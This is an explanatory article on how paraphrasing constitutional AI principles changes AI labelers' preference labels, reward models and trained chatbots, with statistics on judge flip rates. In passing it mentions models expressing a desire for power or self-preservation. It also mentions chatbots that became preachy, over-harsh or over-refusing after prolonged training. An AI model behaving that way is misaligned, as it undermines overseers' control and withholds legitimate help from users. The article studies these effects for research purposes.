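# Random versus systematic label shifts from paraphrasing AI training principles

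## How does the wording of a principle reach a trained model?

AI training principles are short written instructions for judging which of two replies is better. A developer shows a language model a user's message, two possible replies and one principle, and records which reply the model picks. Hundreds of thousands of these picks can serve as training data for a chatbot. But a developer can word the same principle in many ways, and the model may pick a different reply when the wording changes. Part of what the chatbot learns may therefore reflect the phrasing rather than what the developer meant.

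The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers compare pairs of replies and a model learns from their choices. That method typically uses tens of thousands of human judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the workers with a language model for every judgment about harm, and kept human judgments only for helpfulness. They gave the language model a list of 16 principles, which they called a constitution. They argued that these principles deserved careful study because so few sentences now replaced so many human judgments, but admitted to choosing their own in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

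An AI labeler is a language model that applies a principle to responses and returns a preference. Bai and colleagues call it a feedback model, and researchers who use one to grade other models call it a judge. Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues did this work, uses the constitution at two points in training. First, the chatbot criticizes and rewrites its own answers in light of the principles, then trains on the rewritten answers. Principles become preference labels only in the later reinforcement learning phase, which uses the AI labeler.

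### From a principle to a stored label

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his partner Anna has been staying late at her office, and asks how he can read her text messages without her knowledge. The chatbot writes two responses. Response A declines, repeats what he said about Anna's late evenings at the office, and suggests that he talk to her. Response B explains how to install a monitoring app on her phone and contains no details about anyone.

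The labeler now needs a principle, and one that fits is "Choose the response that least invades privacy". It comes from the constitution that Huang, Liao and colleagues built in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) from suggestions and votes by 1,002 American adults. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, a program draws one principle at random for each comparison and assembles a single text for the labeler. The text contains, in order, a few solved examples of the task, the conversation, the principle, the two responses under the headings (A) and (B), and the unfinished line "The answer is:".

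A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The researchers take the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them to sum to one. If the labeler gives 0.42 to (A) and 0.18 to (B), the rescaled values are 0.70 and 0.30. The label consists of these two rescaled values and is stored with the prompt and the responses.

Bai and colleagues call this a soft label. A hard label would record only the winner, with a 1 for Response A and a 0 for Response B. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results, and suspected this was because the labeler's probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well. When they let the labeler reason in writing before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner. In that setting, they forced every probability into the range 0.4 to 0.6 and found that this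 made the final model's behavior less extreme.

How much a rewording changes a label depends on the label's format. Suppose a new wording lowers the labeler's probability for Response A from 0.52 to 0.48. The labeler's choice flips, so a hard label, which records only the choice, changes from 1 to 0. A soft label, which records the probability, changes by only 0.04. If the new wording instead lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the choice and the hard label stay the same, but the soft label changes by 0.30. Counting only flips would therefore miss some changes to soft labels, as in the second case, and overstate others, as in the first.

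Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons from their 16 principles, or about 11,400 for each principle. Rewording one principle could therefore change up to about that many labels.

### From labels to a reward model

The labels train a reward model, a language model adapted to give each response a numerical score. Bai and colleagues call it a preference model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes giving this model the question with Response A and, separately, the question with Response B. The input doesn't include the principle, so at this stage the wording can affect the reward model only through the labels. A rewording that changed no labels would leave the reward model unchanged.

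A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to labels. It gives the probability that Response A beats Response B in terms of their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. If the reward model scores Response A at 1.85 and Response B at 1.00, the margin is 0.85 and the formula gives a probability of 0.70, which matches the label in the example. A margin of zero gives 0.50. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that the same model underlies Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. The paper also points to several well-documented problems with the formula as a model of preferences, though it is still widely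 used.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the probabilities from the formula come as close as possible to the stored labels. For one comparison taken alone, if a new wording lowers the label for Response A from 0.70 to 0.60, the margin that fits the label shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.41. If the label drops to 0.30, the margin becomes −0.85 and the reward model ranks the monitoring app above the refusal.

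Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on about 318,000 comparisons, which combined the AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The reward model has to fit all of them with one set of parameters, so it cannot store a separate score for each response. Instead, it learns which features preferred responses tend to have. A label on one conversation therefore affects the scores of similar responses in others.

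Kundu and colleagues tested how principles affect a reward model by having an AI labeler judge the same questions and response pairs under two constitutions. One constitution targeted specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, and the other contained only general principles about the good of humanity. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the two reward models had to come from the principles. The trait-based reward model was somewhat better at marking down statements that expressed the targeted traits, while the good-for-humanity reward model was better at recognizing ordinary harmful replies. The text of a constitution therefore does affect the scores. However, the two constitutions differed in content as well as wording, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of rephrasing alone.

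### From scores to a trained chatbot

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Bai and colleagues assembled about 1.28 million prompts for this stage, roughly four times the number of labeled comparisons. Neither people nor AI labelers had compared responses to most of those prompts, so the reward model had to generalize from the labels it was trained on.

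Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows as the chatbot's behavior moves away from that of the starting model. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes this as reward minus a weighted measure of drift. The weight can be tiny. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), whose recipe Bai and colleagues reused, set it at 0.001, which typically kept the penalty below 0.1 points of reward.

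A developer can also use the scores without further training, through best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this as a simple stand-in for reinforcement learning, because both methods shift responses toward those the reward model scores highly.

That push can turn a small preference in the scores into a large change in behavior. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their chatbot began adding stock phrases of comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to hostile prompts. It also responded too harshly to harmful requests. They rewrote some principles to steer the labeler away from preachy or accusatory responses, and the chatbot's behavior seemed to improve. However, they judged the improvement by reading samples, without measuring it, and the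 rewritten principles differed in content as well as wording.

In a more controlled comparison, Huang and colleagues trained two chatbots with the same data, settings and random seeds, and varied only the constitution. One chatbot used the public constitution and the other used the "standard" constitution, which Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", which has no counterpart in the standard one. When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the public-constitution chatbot declined and the standard-constitution chatbot started telling one. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the example illustrates a possible effect but doesn't show how large it usually is. The public-constitution chatbot also had lower bias scores in all nine categories of a social bias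 benchmark.

### What counts as a paraphrase

Here, a paraphrase is a rewording meant to preserve a principle's meaning. The 2022 constitution contains two principles that are nearly paraphrases of each other. One reads "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". Another begins "Which of the assistant responses is most harmless, helpful, and honest?" The second lists the same three adjectives in a different order and is phrased as a question rather than an instruction. Few readers would expect the two to favor different responses.

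Other pairs match less closely. Huang and colleagues list two privacy principles as an example of similarity between their constitutions. The public one, which the labeler applied to the question about Anna's messages, favors the response that "least invades privacy". The standard one favors the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". They would probably favor the same response in most conversations, but the first is about invading privacy and the second is about how much personal information the text contains.

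The two principles can favor different responses to the question about Anna's messages. Response B helps a man spy on his partner, so Response A should win under the public principle. Read literally, the standard principle favors Response B, because Response A repeats details about Anna and Response B contains none. An AI labeler might look past the literal wording and pick Response A both times. If its choice did change, that would not show that the labeler was unreliable, because the two instructions differ in meaning. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers must first check that both wordings mean the same thing, and near-paraphrases like these can differ in ways that are easy to miss.

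People who write constitutions make many such choices of wording. Huang and colleagues had to turn suggestions from the public, such as "AI should be respectful", into instructions for comparing two responses, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also merged overlapping suggestions by hand. They tried to change as little as possible, but acknowledged that both the rewording and the merging left room for their own judgment. Kundu and colleagues call the exact statements in their good-for-humanity constitution somewhat arbitrary. Three of those statements prefer the response that is "less of an overall threat to humanity", "less existentially risky for the human race" or "less risky for humanity in the long run". A reader could take these as three versions of one principle, although only the last mentions a time span.

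Anthropic has since moved away from short lists. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the reasons behind its values. The company says its approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023, so the details of its current training can't be inferred from the 2022 procedure. Claude still uses the document to produce "rankings of possible responses", among other training data, and its wording can still affect which response ranks highest.

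No known study has traced the effects of paraphrasing a principle from the labels through to a trained chatbot. The effects would depend on whether the changed labels consistently favor one kind of response. Suppose that a rewording flips 500 of the 11,400 labels that rest on one principle. If the flips are unrelated to the content of the responses, they contain no consistent pattern for the reward model to learn. If most of them favor responses that leave out personal details, the reward model may learn to score such responses higher, and reinforcement learning will then encourage the habit on prompts that the labeler never saw.

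## What makes a label shift random or systematic, and how can the two be told apart?

Changes to labels can cancel out or add up, depending on which responses they favor. The difference is easiest to see when a label is written as a sum of parts in log-odds. The log-odds for Response A are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the labeler's probability for Response A to its probability for Response B. A probability of 0.50 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.70 gives 0.85. The log-odds also equal the reward margin that best fits the label, so a change in the log-odds changes that margin by the same amount.

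### The parts of a label

For a pair of responses i and a wording w of the principle, the labeler's log-odds for Response A are:

log-odds = q_i + b_w × d_i + e_iw + n

- q_i is the quality difference, meaning how much better Response A satisfies the principle than Response B in the labeler's estimate. A true paraphrase doesn't change it.
- d_i is how much more of some feature Response A has than Response B. The feature could be length, cautious phrasing, or particular words from the principle.
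- b_w is the weight that the labeler gives to that feature under wording w. It is the same for every pair.
- e_iw is a leftover, which covers any other effect of that wording on that pair.
- n is decoding noise, which changes when the labeler receives the identical prompt again.

Suppose the man from the earlier example asks again how to read Anna's messages, and this time both responses decline. Response A contains "that would invade her privacy", and Response B contains "Anna should decide who reads her messages". The principle is "Choose the response that least invades privacy", so Response A shares two words with it and Response B shares none. Say the labeler finds Response B slightly better (q = −0.2), adds 0.3 for each shared word, and has a leftover of −0.1. With no decoding noise, the sum is −0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57 for Response A.

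The developer then rewords the principle as "Choose the response that intrudes least on people's personal lives". The words "invade" and "privacy" no longer match anything in the principle, so the labeler's weight on them drops to zero. If the leftover is now +0.05, the sum is −0.15 and the probability for Response A is 0.46, so the choice flips to Response B.

Subtracting the old sum from the new one isolates the effect of the rewording:

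change = (b_new − b_old) × d_i + (e_new − e_old) + change in noise

The quality difference cancels out. The change in weight produces a systematic shift because, across all pairs that differ in the feature, it either always favors the response with more of the feature or always favors the one with less. In the example, it contributed −0.6, and the change in the leftover contributed +0.15. If the leftovers are unrelated to any feature of the responses, they produce a random shift, which helps responses with the feature in some pairs and hurts them in others.

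Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a similar sum to study language models that grade text. The sum has separate terms for the item, the wording, the combination of item and wording, and the noise between reruns. Messing assumes that the combination term varies independently from one item to the next, so its effect on an average shrinks as researchers add items. That assumption suits the leftovers but not the feature term, because all pairs labeled under one wording share the same weight. Labeling more pairs under that wording therefore doesn't shrink the feature term's effect.

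Leftover variation can also look random only because nobody has checked the feature that explains it. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that several language models gave to the same texts, and its leftover term mixes noise with systematic differences in how particular models interpret particular texts. Similarly, the label flips caused by rewording a principle might show no pattern when a developer sorts them by length, yet lean heavily toward cautious responses. A developer can therefore rule out a lean toward the features they have measured, but cannot show that a shift is random in every respect.

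### Why a labeler at temperature zero still produces noise

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model picks something other than its most probable continuation. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. A labeler that did this perfectly would always give the same prompt the same label, so the decoding noise n would be zero.

Rewording a principle changes the numbers the model computes at every later step, so the log-odds rise slightly on some pairs and fall slightly on others. Where the two responses are nearly tied, a small change is enough to flip the choice. This process involves no chance, but the flips can still be unrelated to any feature of the responses. Similarly, a computer's random-number generator follows a fixed rule but produces digits without a visible pattern.

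Relabeling with the same wording reproduces the same leftovers, so averaging many reruns removes only the decoding noise. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, likewise found that averaging language models' repeated scores of student essays made the scores more stable but not more accurate. The soft labels of Bai and colleagues avoid decoding noise but still contain both the leftovers and the feature weight.

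A hard label at temperature zero can also hide how close a decision was. As Messing points out, a model that always takes the most probable answer gives a single output even when other answers are almost as probable.

Setting the temperature to zero rarely removes decoding noise entirely. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four AI judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. On items where the main judge ever changed its verdict, the flip rate was about 40%. Ayyagari suspects causes in the servers, such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but did not isolate them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models score answers to a Thai bar exam three times at temperature zero, and only Claude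 4.6 Opus was effectively deterministic.

Higher temperatures add much more noise. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their own verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one.

### Shifts in strictness

Some rewordings cause a threshold shift, in which the labeler becomes stricter or more lenient with every response. This has a large effect when the labeler judges responses one at a time, but usually a small one when it compares two.

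In the first pair of responses to the man's question, Response A declines and Response B explains how to install a monitoring app. A labeler might rate their risk at 2 and 6 out of 10. If a lenient wording leads it to call anything above 7 unsafe, both pass. If a stricter wording lowers the cutoff to 5, Response B fails, and at a cutoff of 1, both fail. But Response A is rated less risky whatever the cutoff, so a labeler that compares the two should pick it each time.

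In symbols, let s(A) and s(B) be the labeler's ratings of the two responses, and let t_w be the amount that wording w adds to every rating. The comparison depends on the difference:

(s(A) + t_w) − (s(B) + t_w) = s(A) − s(B)

The threshold term t_w cancels.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured how large threshold shifts can be. They gave AI judges a written safety policy and records of other AI systems' actions, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. They then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Of the 516 flips across five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The two policies deliberately differed in meaning, so this wasn't a test of paraphrases, but it shows that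 nearly all flips in single verdicts can go one way without any preference for one kind of response over another.

Researchers often separate strictness from accuracy with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It starts from the hit rate H, here the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and the false alarm rate FA, the share of safe requests that it also refuses. A function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Two numbers then describe the model:

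d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The first, d′, measures how well the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, the criterion c, measures strictness. A lower criterion means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to 13 models under eight families of instructions. The average criterion was 0.302 under instructions that emphasized refusal and 0.553 under instructions that emphasized answering. Every model was stricter under the refusal instructions. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, the first criterion corresponds to refusing about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, and the second to refusing about 74% and 4%. The size of the effect may not carry over to paraphrased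 principles, because the models were answering requests rather than labeling responses, and the instructions set different priorities.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' judgments of texts. Manipulations meant to bias the answers moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons and d′ in only 3. One manipulation stated how common a category was. For an ideal judge, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% would add 2.77 to the log-odds for every text, which is exactly a threshold shift. The models moved by different amounts, and for models trained further after the initial stage, the amount depended on the statement's wording.

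Strictness also differs between labelers. Sunkavalli had 12 language models grade Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their average severity differed by as much as 219 points. Their scores still correlated similarly with human scores, because a constant difference in level doesn't affect correlation. Paraphrasing the grading guide mostly preserved the models' order from harshest to mildest in Portuguese, but less so in English, which suggests that rewording can change the strictness of some models more than others.

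#### When strictness doesn't cancel

Much of the variation in AI judges' scores is shared by all the responses to a prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 74% of the variance in scores was between prompts and 26% was between responses to the same prompt. This shared variation doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores highest.

The cancellation can fail if the labeler scores each response separately on a coarse scale. In the same study, the judge used about 20 score levels, and 66.5% of response pairs tied. A very strict wording might push two weak responses to the bottom of such a scale and erase the difference between them. This problem doesn't arise in Bai and colleagues' procedure, where the labeler sees both responses and gives one probability for the choice.

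A stricter wording can also be stricter about one feature. Suppose it lowers the rating of a response without a warning by 2 points and the rating of a response with a warning by 1. When the two are compared, only 1 point cancels, and the remaining point favors the response with the warning. Comparison labels can therefore shift systematically even when the rewording seemed to change only how strict the labeler was.

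Direct comparisons may reveal biases that don't show up in separate scores. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one AI judge of recorded speech gave louder and quieter versions the same average score when it heard them separately, but preferred the louder version 59.1% of the time in direct comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also notes, in its review of earlier work, that comparisons are more biased than separate scores toward superficial traits such as length and tone. A developer who wants to know how a rewording affects preference labels should therefore test it on comparisons, since results from safe-or-unsafe verdicts could overstate or understate the effect.

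### The same flip rate with and without a lean

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 pairs of responses under an original wording and a paraphrase, and 500 labels flip. In each pair, one response repeats more of the paraphrase's words than the other. The flips might split evenly, with 250 going toward the response that repeats more and 250 going away from it, or 400 might go toward it and 100 away.

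The flip rate is 5% in both cases. The number of labels that favor the higher-echo response doesn't change with the even split, but rises by 400 − 100 = 300, or 3% of all pairs, with the uneven split. If the labeler chose the higher-echo response half the time under the original wording, it now does so 53% of the time.

Random flips won't split exactly in half. If each of the 500 flips has an equal chance of going either way, the number going toward the higher-echo response will fall between 228 and 272 about 95% of the time. The net lean will then be at most 0.44 percentage points in either direction. With a million pairs and 50,000 flips, that limit falls to about 0.04 points, but an 80/20 split would still produce a net lean of 3 points. Adding data therefore shrinks the average effect of a random shift but not that of a systematic one.

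Ayyagari's reruns show this cancellation for decoding noise. The main judge changed about 5% of its verdicts from run to run, but no model went from winning to losing against the baseline overall. The cancellation was less complete for two noisier judges, whose lists of top models changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

Even when random shifts cancel out in the total, the 500 individual labels have still changed. The reward model trains on those labels, so the shifts add errors to its training data.

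### Checking that the paraphrases are equivalent

A test for a lean begins by checking that the paraphrases have the same meaning, because a change in meaning can look just like a bias. If a developer treated the public and standard privacy principles as paraphrases, some labels would probably flip toward responses with fewer personal details, and the developer might report a bias caused by wording. But those flips would come from a change in the quality difference q_i, which would be largest for pairs that differ in personal details.

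Much smaller edits can have this effect. Weng and colleagues rewrote a policy so that it described safe behavior before unsafe behavior. Three of the four judges they tested then flipped toward "safe" significantly more often than toward "unsafe". They didn't count the edit as a full paraphrase, because it also changed which verdict the policy favors when the evidence is unclear. A developer who saw only a change of order would have mistaken the shift for a wording bias.

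A careless edit can also make wording in general seem to matter more than it does. Messing tested several versions of a prompt on a multiple-choice benchmark and excluded one that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because it led to many cut-off responses. Without that version, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. If Messing had kept it and marked the cut-off responses as wrong, the figure would have been 70%.

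Researchers disagree about how much a paraphrase may change. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allows only typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, on the grounds that full-sentence rewrites "effectively constitute a new measurement instrument". By that standard, few rewordings that a constitution's writers might consider would count as paraphrases. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, allowed whole instructions to differ and used automatic checks to confirm that both versions called for the same set of answers and that neither reversed the question. They acknowledge that no independent person or model compared the meanings, and that the implied threshold might still shift between versions. Weng and colleagues had three people check each rewrite.

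A more direct check is to ask people to label a sample of the same pairs under both wordings. If their choices shift in the same direction as the labeler's, the wordings probably differ in meaning. The check isn't conclusive, because people can react to phrasing too, but it tests whether the wordings are equivalent for the decisions the developer cares about.

### Separating wording from decoding noise

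The developer also needs to rerun the original wording unchanged to see how many labels flip anyway. *Brittlebench* (2026) omitted this step and ran each version of a prompt only once per item, so its estimate of the effect of wording may include decoding noise and is only an upper limit.

Weng and colleagues ran the original policy three times at temperature zero and subtracted the rate of disagreement between those runs from the flip rate after a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but its rate of disagreement between identical runs was 6.8%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to wording could be decoding noise.

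Bellibatlu and colleagues ran both wordings twice and compared a judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement with itself on the same wording. They showed that the expected gap, or excess flip rate, equals half the sum of the squared changes in the answer probabilities. With two possible answers, this is the squared change in the probability of either one. If a rewording lowers the probability of Response A from 0.90 to 0.60, the expected excess flip rate is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. If it raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.90, the result is the same. Because squaring removes the sign, the excess flip rate measures how much the labels changed but not in which direction.

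### Sorting the flips

To find a lean, the developer has to sort the flips by the feature in question. They should first remove any effect of the order in which the labeler sees the responses. A new wording might make the labeler favor whichever response comes first, which would look like echo bias if the higher-echo response came first more often. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the log-odds for the same response, which cancels any constant preference for the first position.

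In an earlier version of JudgeSense, the correct response always came first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have looked perfectly accurate and stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, and the current one presents every pair in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't remove decoding noise, however. On one judge, Ayyagari measured flip rates of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other.

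The developer then computes the feature difference for each flipped pair. For vocabulary echo, this could be the number of the paraphrase's distinctive words in Response A minus the number in Response B. The developer drops pairs with no difference. Each remaining flip goes either toward the response with more echo or away from it. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both directions were equally likely. For a split of 400 to 100, that probability is practically zero.

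Several complications can mislead this test:

- Longer responses tend to contain more words of every kind, including the principle's. A lean toward length can therefore look like a lean toward echo, unless the developer compares responses of similar length or estimates both effects together.
- A developer who tests 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm. It is safer to choose the features before looking at the flips.
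- The two orders of a pair are not separate pieces of evidence. Each pair should count once.
- An even split may be the wrong expectation if the original labels were already lopsided. Suppose the labeler originally chose the higher-echo response in 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the new wording causes it to flip 5% of all labels at random. Then 350 flips go away from echo and 150 go toward it, even though the labeler has no new preference. This is less of a concern when most flips come from near-ties, because a small random push moves about as many of those in each direction.

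### How many flips the test needs

The number of flips required depends on how strong a lean the developer wants to detect. Suppose the true split is 60/40, the significance level is 5%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the lean. The standard approximation is:

flips needed = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the power). The values 0.5 and √(0.6 × 0.4) are the standard deviations of a single flip without and with a lean. The 0.1 is the difference between a 50% share and a 60% share.

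Only flipped pairs count, so the number of pairs to label is much larger than the number of flips needed. If 4.5% of labels flip, which is close to the average excess Bellibatlu and colleagues found when judges chose between two responses, getting 194 flips requires labeling about 4,300 pairs. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Split of flips | Flips needed | Pairs needed if 4.5% flip |
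|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | about 780 | about 17,000 |
| 60/40 | 194 | about 4,300 |
| 70/30 | 47 | about 1,000 |
| 80/20 | 20 | about 440 |

Bai and colleagues had about 11,400 labeled comparisons for each principle. At a flip rate of 4.5%, relabeling all of them under one paraphrase would produce about 510 flips, enough to detect a split of roughly 56/44. A test on a few hundred pairs would detect only a very strong lean, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the paraphrase's flips are random.

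### How decoding noise dilutes a lean

Flips from decoding noise tend to go equally in both directions, so they pull the observed split toward 50/50. Suppose that 300 of 500 flips come from the wording, with 240 toward echo and 60 away from it, and the other 200 come from decoding noise, with 100 in each direction. The developer sees 340 flips toward echo and 160 away from it, a 68/32 split, although the wording flips alone split 80/20.

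The net lean is 180 labels with or without the noise, or 1.8 percentage points if the developer labeled 10,000 pairs. Noise only makes this estimate less certain. The net lean as a share of all pairs is therefore a better figure to report than the split alone. Noise also makes the split harder to detect. If half the flips are noise, a true split of 60/40 appears as 55/45, and the developer needs about 780 flips to detect it instead of 194.

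Subtracting a rerun baseline corrects for this only in part. Both kinds of flip occur mostly on near-ties, and a labeler that already disagrees with itself on those pairs has little agreement left to lose when the wording changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this when they tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same choices between responses in two ways. Rewording reduced its agreement by 8.1 percentage points beyond the baseline through a direct connection, but by only 1.2 points through an agent program that sent items in batches and added noise. They concluded that the noise was hiding the judge's sensitivity to wording, and their main analysis disregards any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

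A developer who can read the labeler's probabilities can calculate the change in log-odds for every pair, average it over a few reruns, and regress it on the feature difference. The slope estimates b_new − b_old, the change in the labeler's weight on the feature. This method uses all 10,000 pairs instead of only the 500 that flipped, and it can detect a systematic shift that moves soft labels without changing the labeler's choice.

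## How many labels change when only the wording changes?

When an AI labeler chooses between two responses, rewording its instruction changes roughly 3% to 5% of its choices, beyond those that change anyway on a rerun. This estimate is an average over about 20 labelers and comes from JudgeSense, a benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues built to separate the two effects. Individual labelers range from no measurable change to 13%. Labelers that give ratings on a scale change their answers much more often.

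### The JudgeSense experiment

The benchmark contains 880 items from existing datasets that people had already labeled. They cover four tasks:

- Factuality: the judge says whether a statement is correct (250 statements).
- Coherence: the judge rates how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 (250 summaries).
- Relevance: the judge picks the passage that better fits a search query (250 pairs).
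- Preference: the judge picks the better of two chatbot responses (130 pairs).

The preference task is the closest to labeling for training. Every pair had votes from at least two people and a clear majority for one response. The researchers also included equal numbers of pairs in which people preferred the longer and the shorter response, so a judge that always picked the longer one would do no better than chance.

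Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges from eight companies, all but one at temperature zero. Each task had five instructions meant to be equivalent. In the preference task, for example, one was a question about which response "is better" and another was to "pick the stronger response". Each judge saw every item with two of the five instructions and answered each version twice.

The main result is the excess flip rate, which is how much less often a judge agrees with itself across different wordings than on repeats of the same wording. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same factuality verdict every time it saw an identical prompt, but agreed across wordings on only 95.6% of 250 statements. Its excess flip rate was therefore 4.4 percentage points, or 11 excess flips.

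### Why a noisy judge looks stable

Decoding noise can hide sensitivity to wording, as it did when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran through an agent program. Suppose a noise-free judge slightly prefers Response A under one wording and Response B under another. Repeated runs with the same wording always produce the same label, but changing the wording always flips it, so agreement on that pair drops by 100 percentage points.

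Now suppose noise makes the judge pick Response A 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. Two runs of the same wording agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two runs with different wordings agree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Agreement falls by only 4 points, although the new wording still reverses the judge's usual choice.

On the coherence task, the losses alone would make a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash look more stable than Llama 3.1 8B. The DeepSeek judge's loss was only 0.2 points, but it changed 37.2% of its ratings after a rewording and 37% on a rerun. Llama's loss was 33.2 points because it changed 33.2% of its ratings after a rewording and none on a rerun.

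The main analysis excludes such judges by requiring at least 90% self-agreement. This cutoff affects the average loss because self-agreement is one of the two numbers used to calculate it. Including these judges would lower the average loss from 4.5 to 4.2 points on preference and from 18.1 to 15.8 on coherence, but raise it from 3.4 to 3.9 on relevance.

### How much agreement the judges lost

| Task | Average loss of agreement | Judges counted | Clearly above 0.02 once judges are grouped by company? |
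|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.181 | 19 | Yes |
| Factuality | 0.057 | 24 | Yes |
| Preference | 0.045 | 20 | No |
| Relevance | 0.034 | 24 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, as the smallest that matters in practice. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it isn't fully independent of the data. Testing whether the loss is above zero would show little, because even a tiny change in a judge's answer probabilities produces an expected loss above zero.

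All four tasks clear the threshold if each judge counts as separate evidence. But seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so if one Qwen model is sensitive to a phrase, the others may be too. Grouping judges by company leaves the averages unchanged but makes them more uncertain. For preference, the standard error becomes 0.012, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The loss on preference is probably real, but it could be too small to matter by the researchers' standard.

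Judges also differed widely on the preference task. Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 8.1 and Gemma 4 31B lost 0.4. The DeepSeek judge that looked stable on coherence had the lowest loss, zero. But its self-agreement on preference items was exactly 90%, the minimum to qualify, so its zero is weak evidence of stability. Gemma's low loss is more convincing because its self-agreement was 99.6%.

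If these rates carried over to the roughly 11,400 labels behind each principle in the 2022 constitution, one rewording would cause about 50 excess flips with Gemma as the labeler and about 1,500 with Llama 4 Scout. The figures for single judges are rough, however. For 13 of the 20, the measured loss was too small for the test to detect reliably.

Larger models were not consistently more stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They lost 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance and 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 on factuality, so the 14-billion model lost the least on both. On preference, the 14-billion model lost 5.0 points and the 32-billion model lost 2.7, while the 8-billion model was too noisy to include. Three models from one family can't settle whether size matters in general, but a developer shouldn't assume that a larger labeler will be less sensitive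 to wording.

### Ratings change more often than choices

Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. A move from 3 to 4 counts as a changed answer, even though the judge's assessment of the summary may have barely changed. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and ratings of 1 to 3 into "low", the average loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074. It was still the largest of the four, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality, down from about three times. A different cutoff between "high" and "low" would give a different figure.

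The low figures for choices between two texts may hide a similar effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that judges may be stable when they choose between two texts, or that a two-way answer may be too coarse to reveal their instability. A developer who trains on soft labels could therefore see larger changes than the 4.5% suggests.

### The withdrawn first version

An earlier version of JudgeSense reached different conclusions, but its figures are no longer usable. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew it after reviewers found serious faults. It always put the correct response first, and it had only 75 items, which the researchers had written into the program's code but described as coming from established benchmarks.

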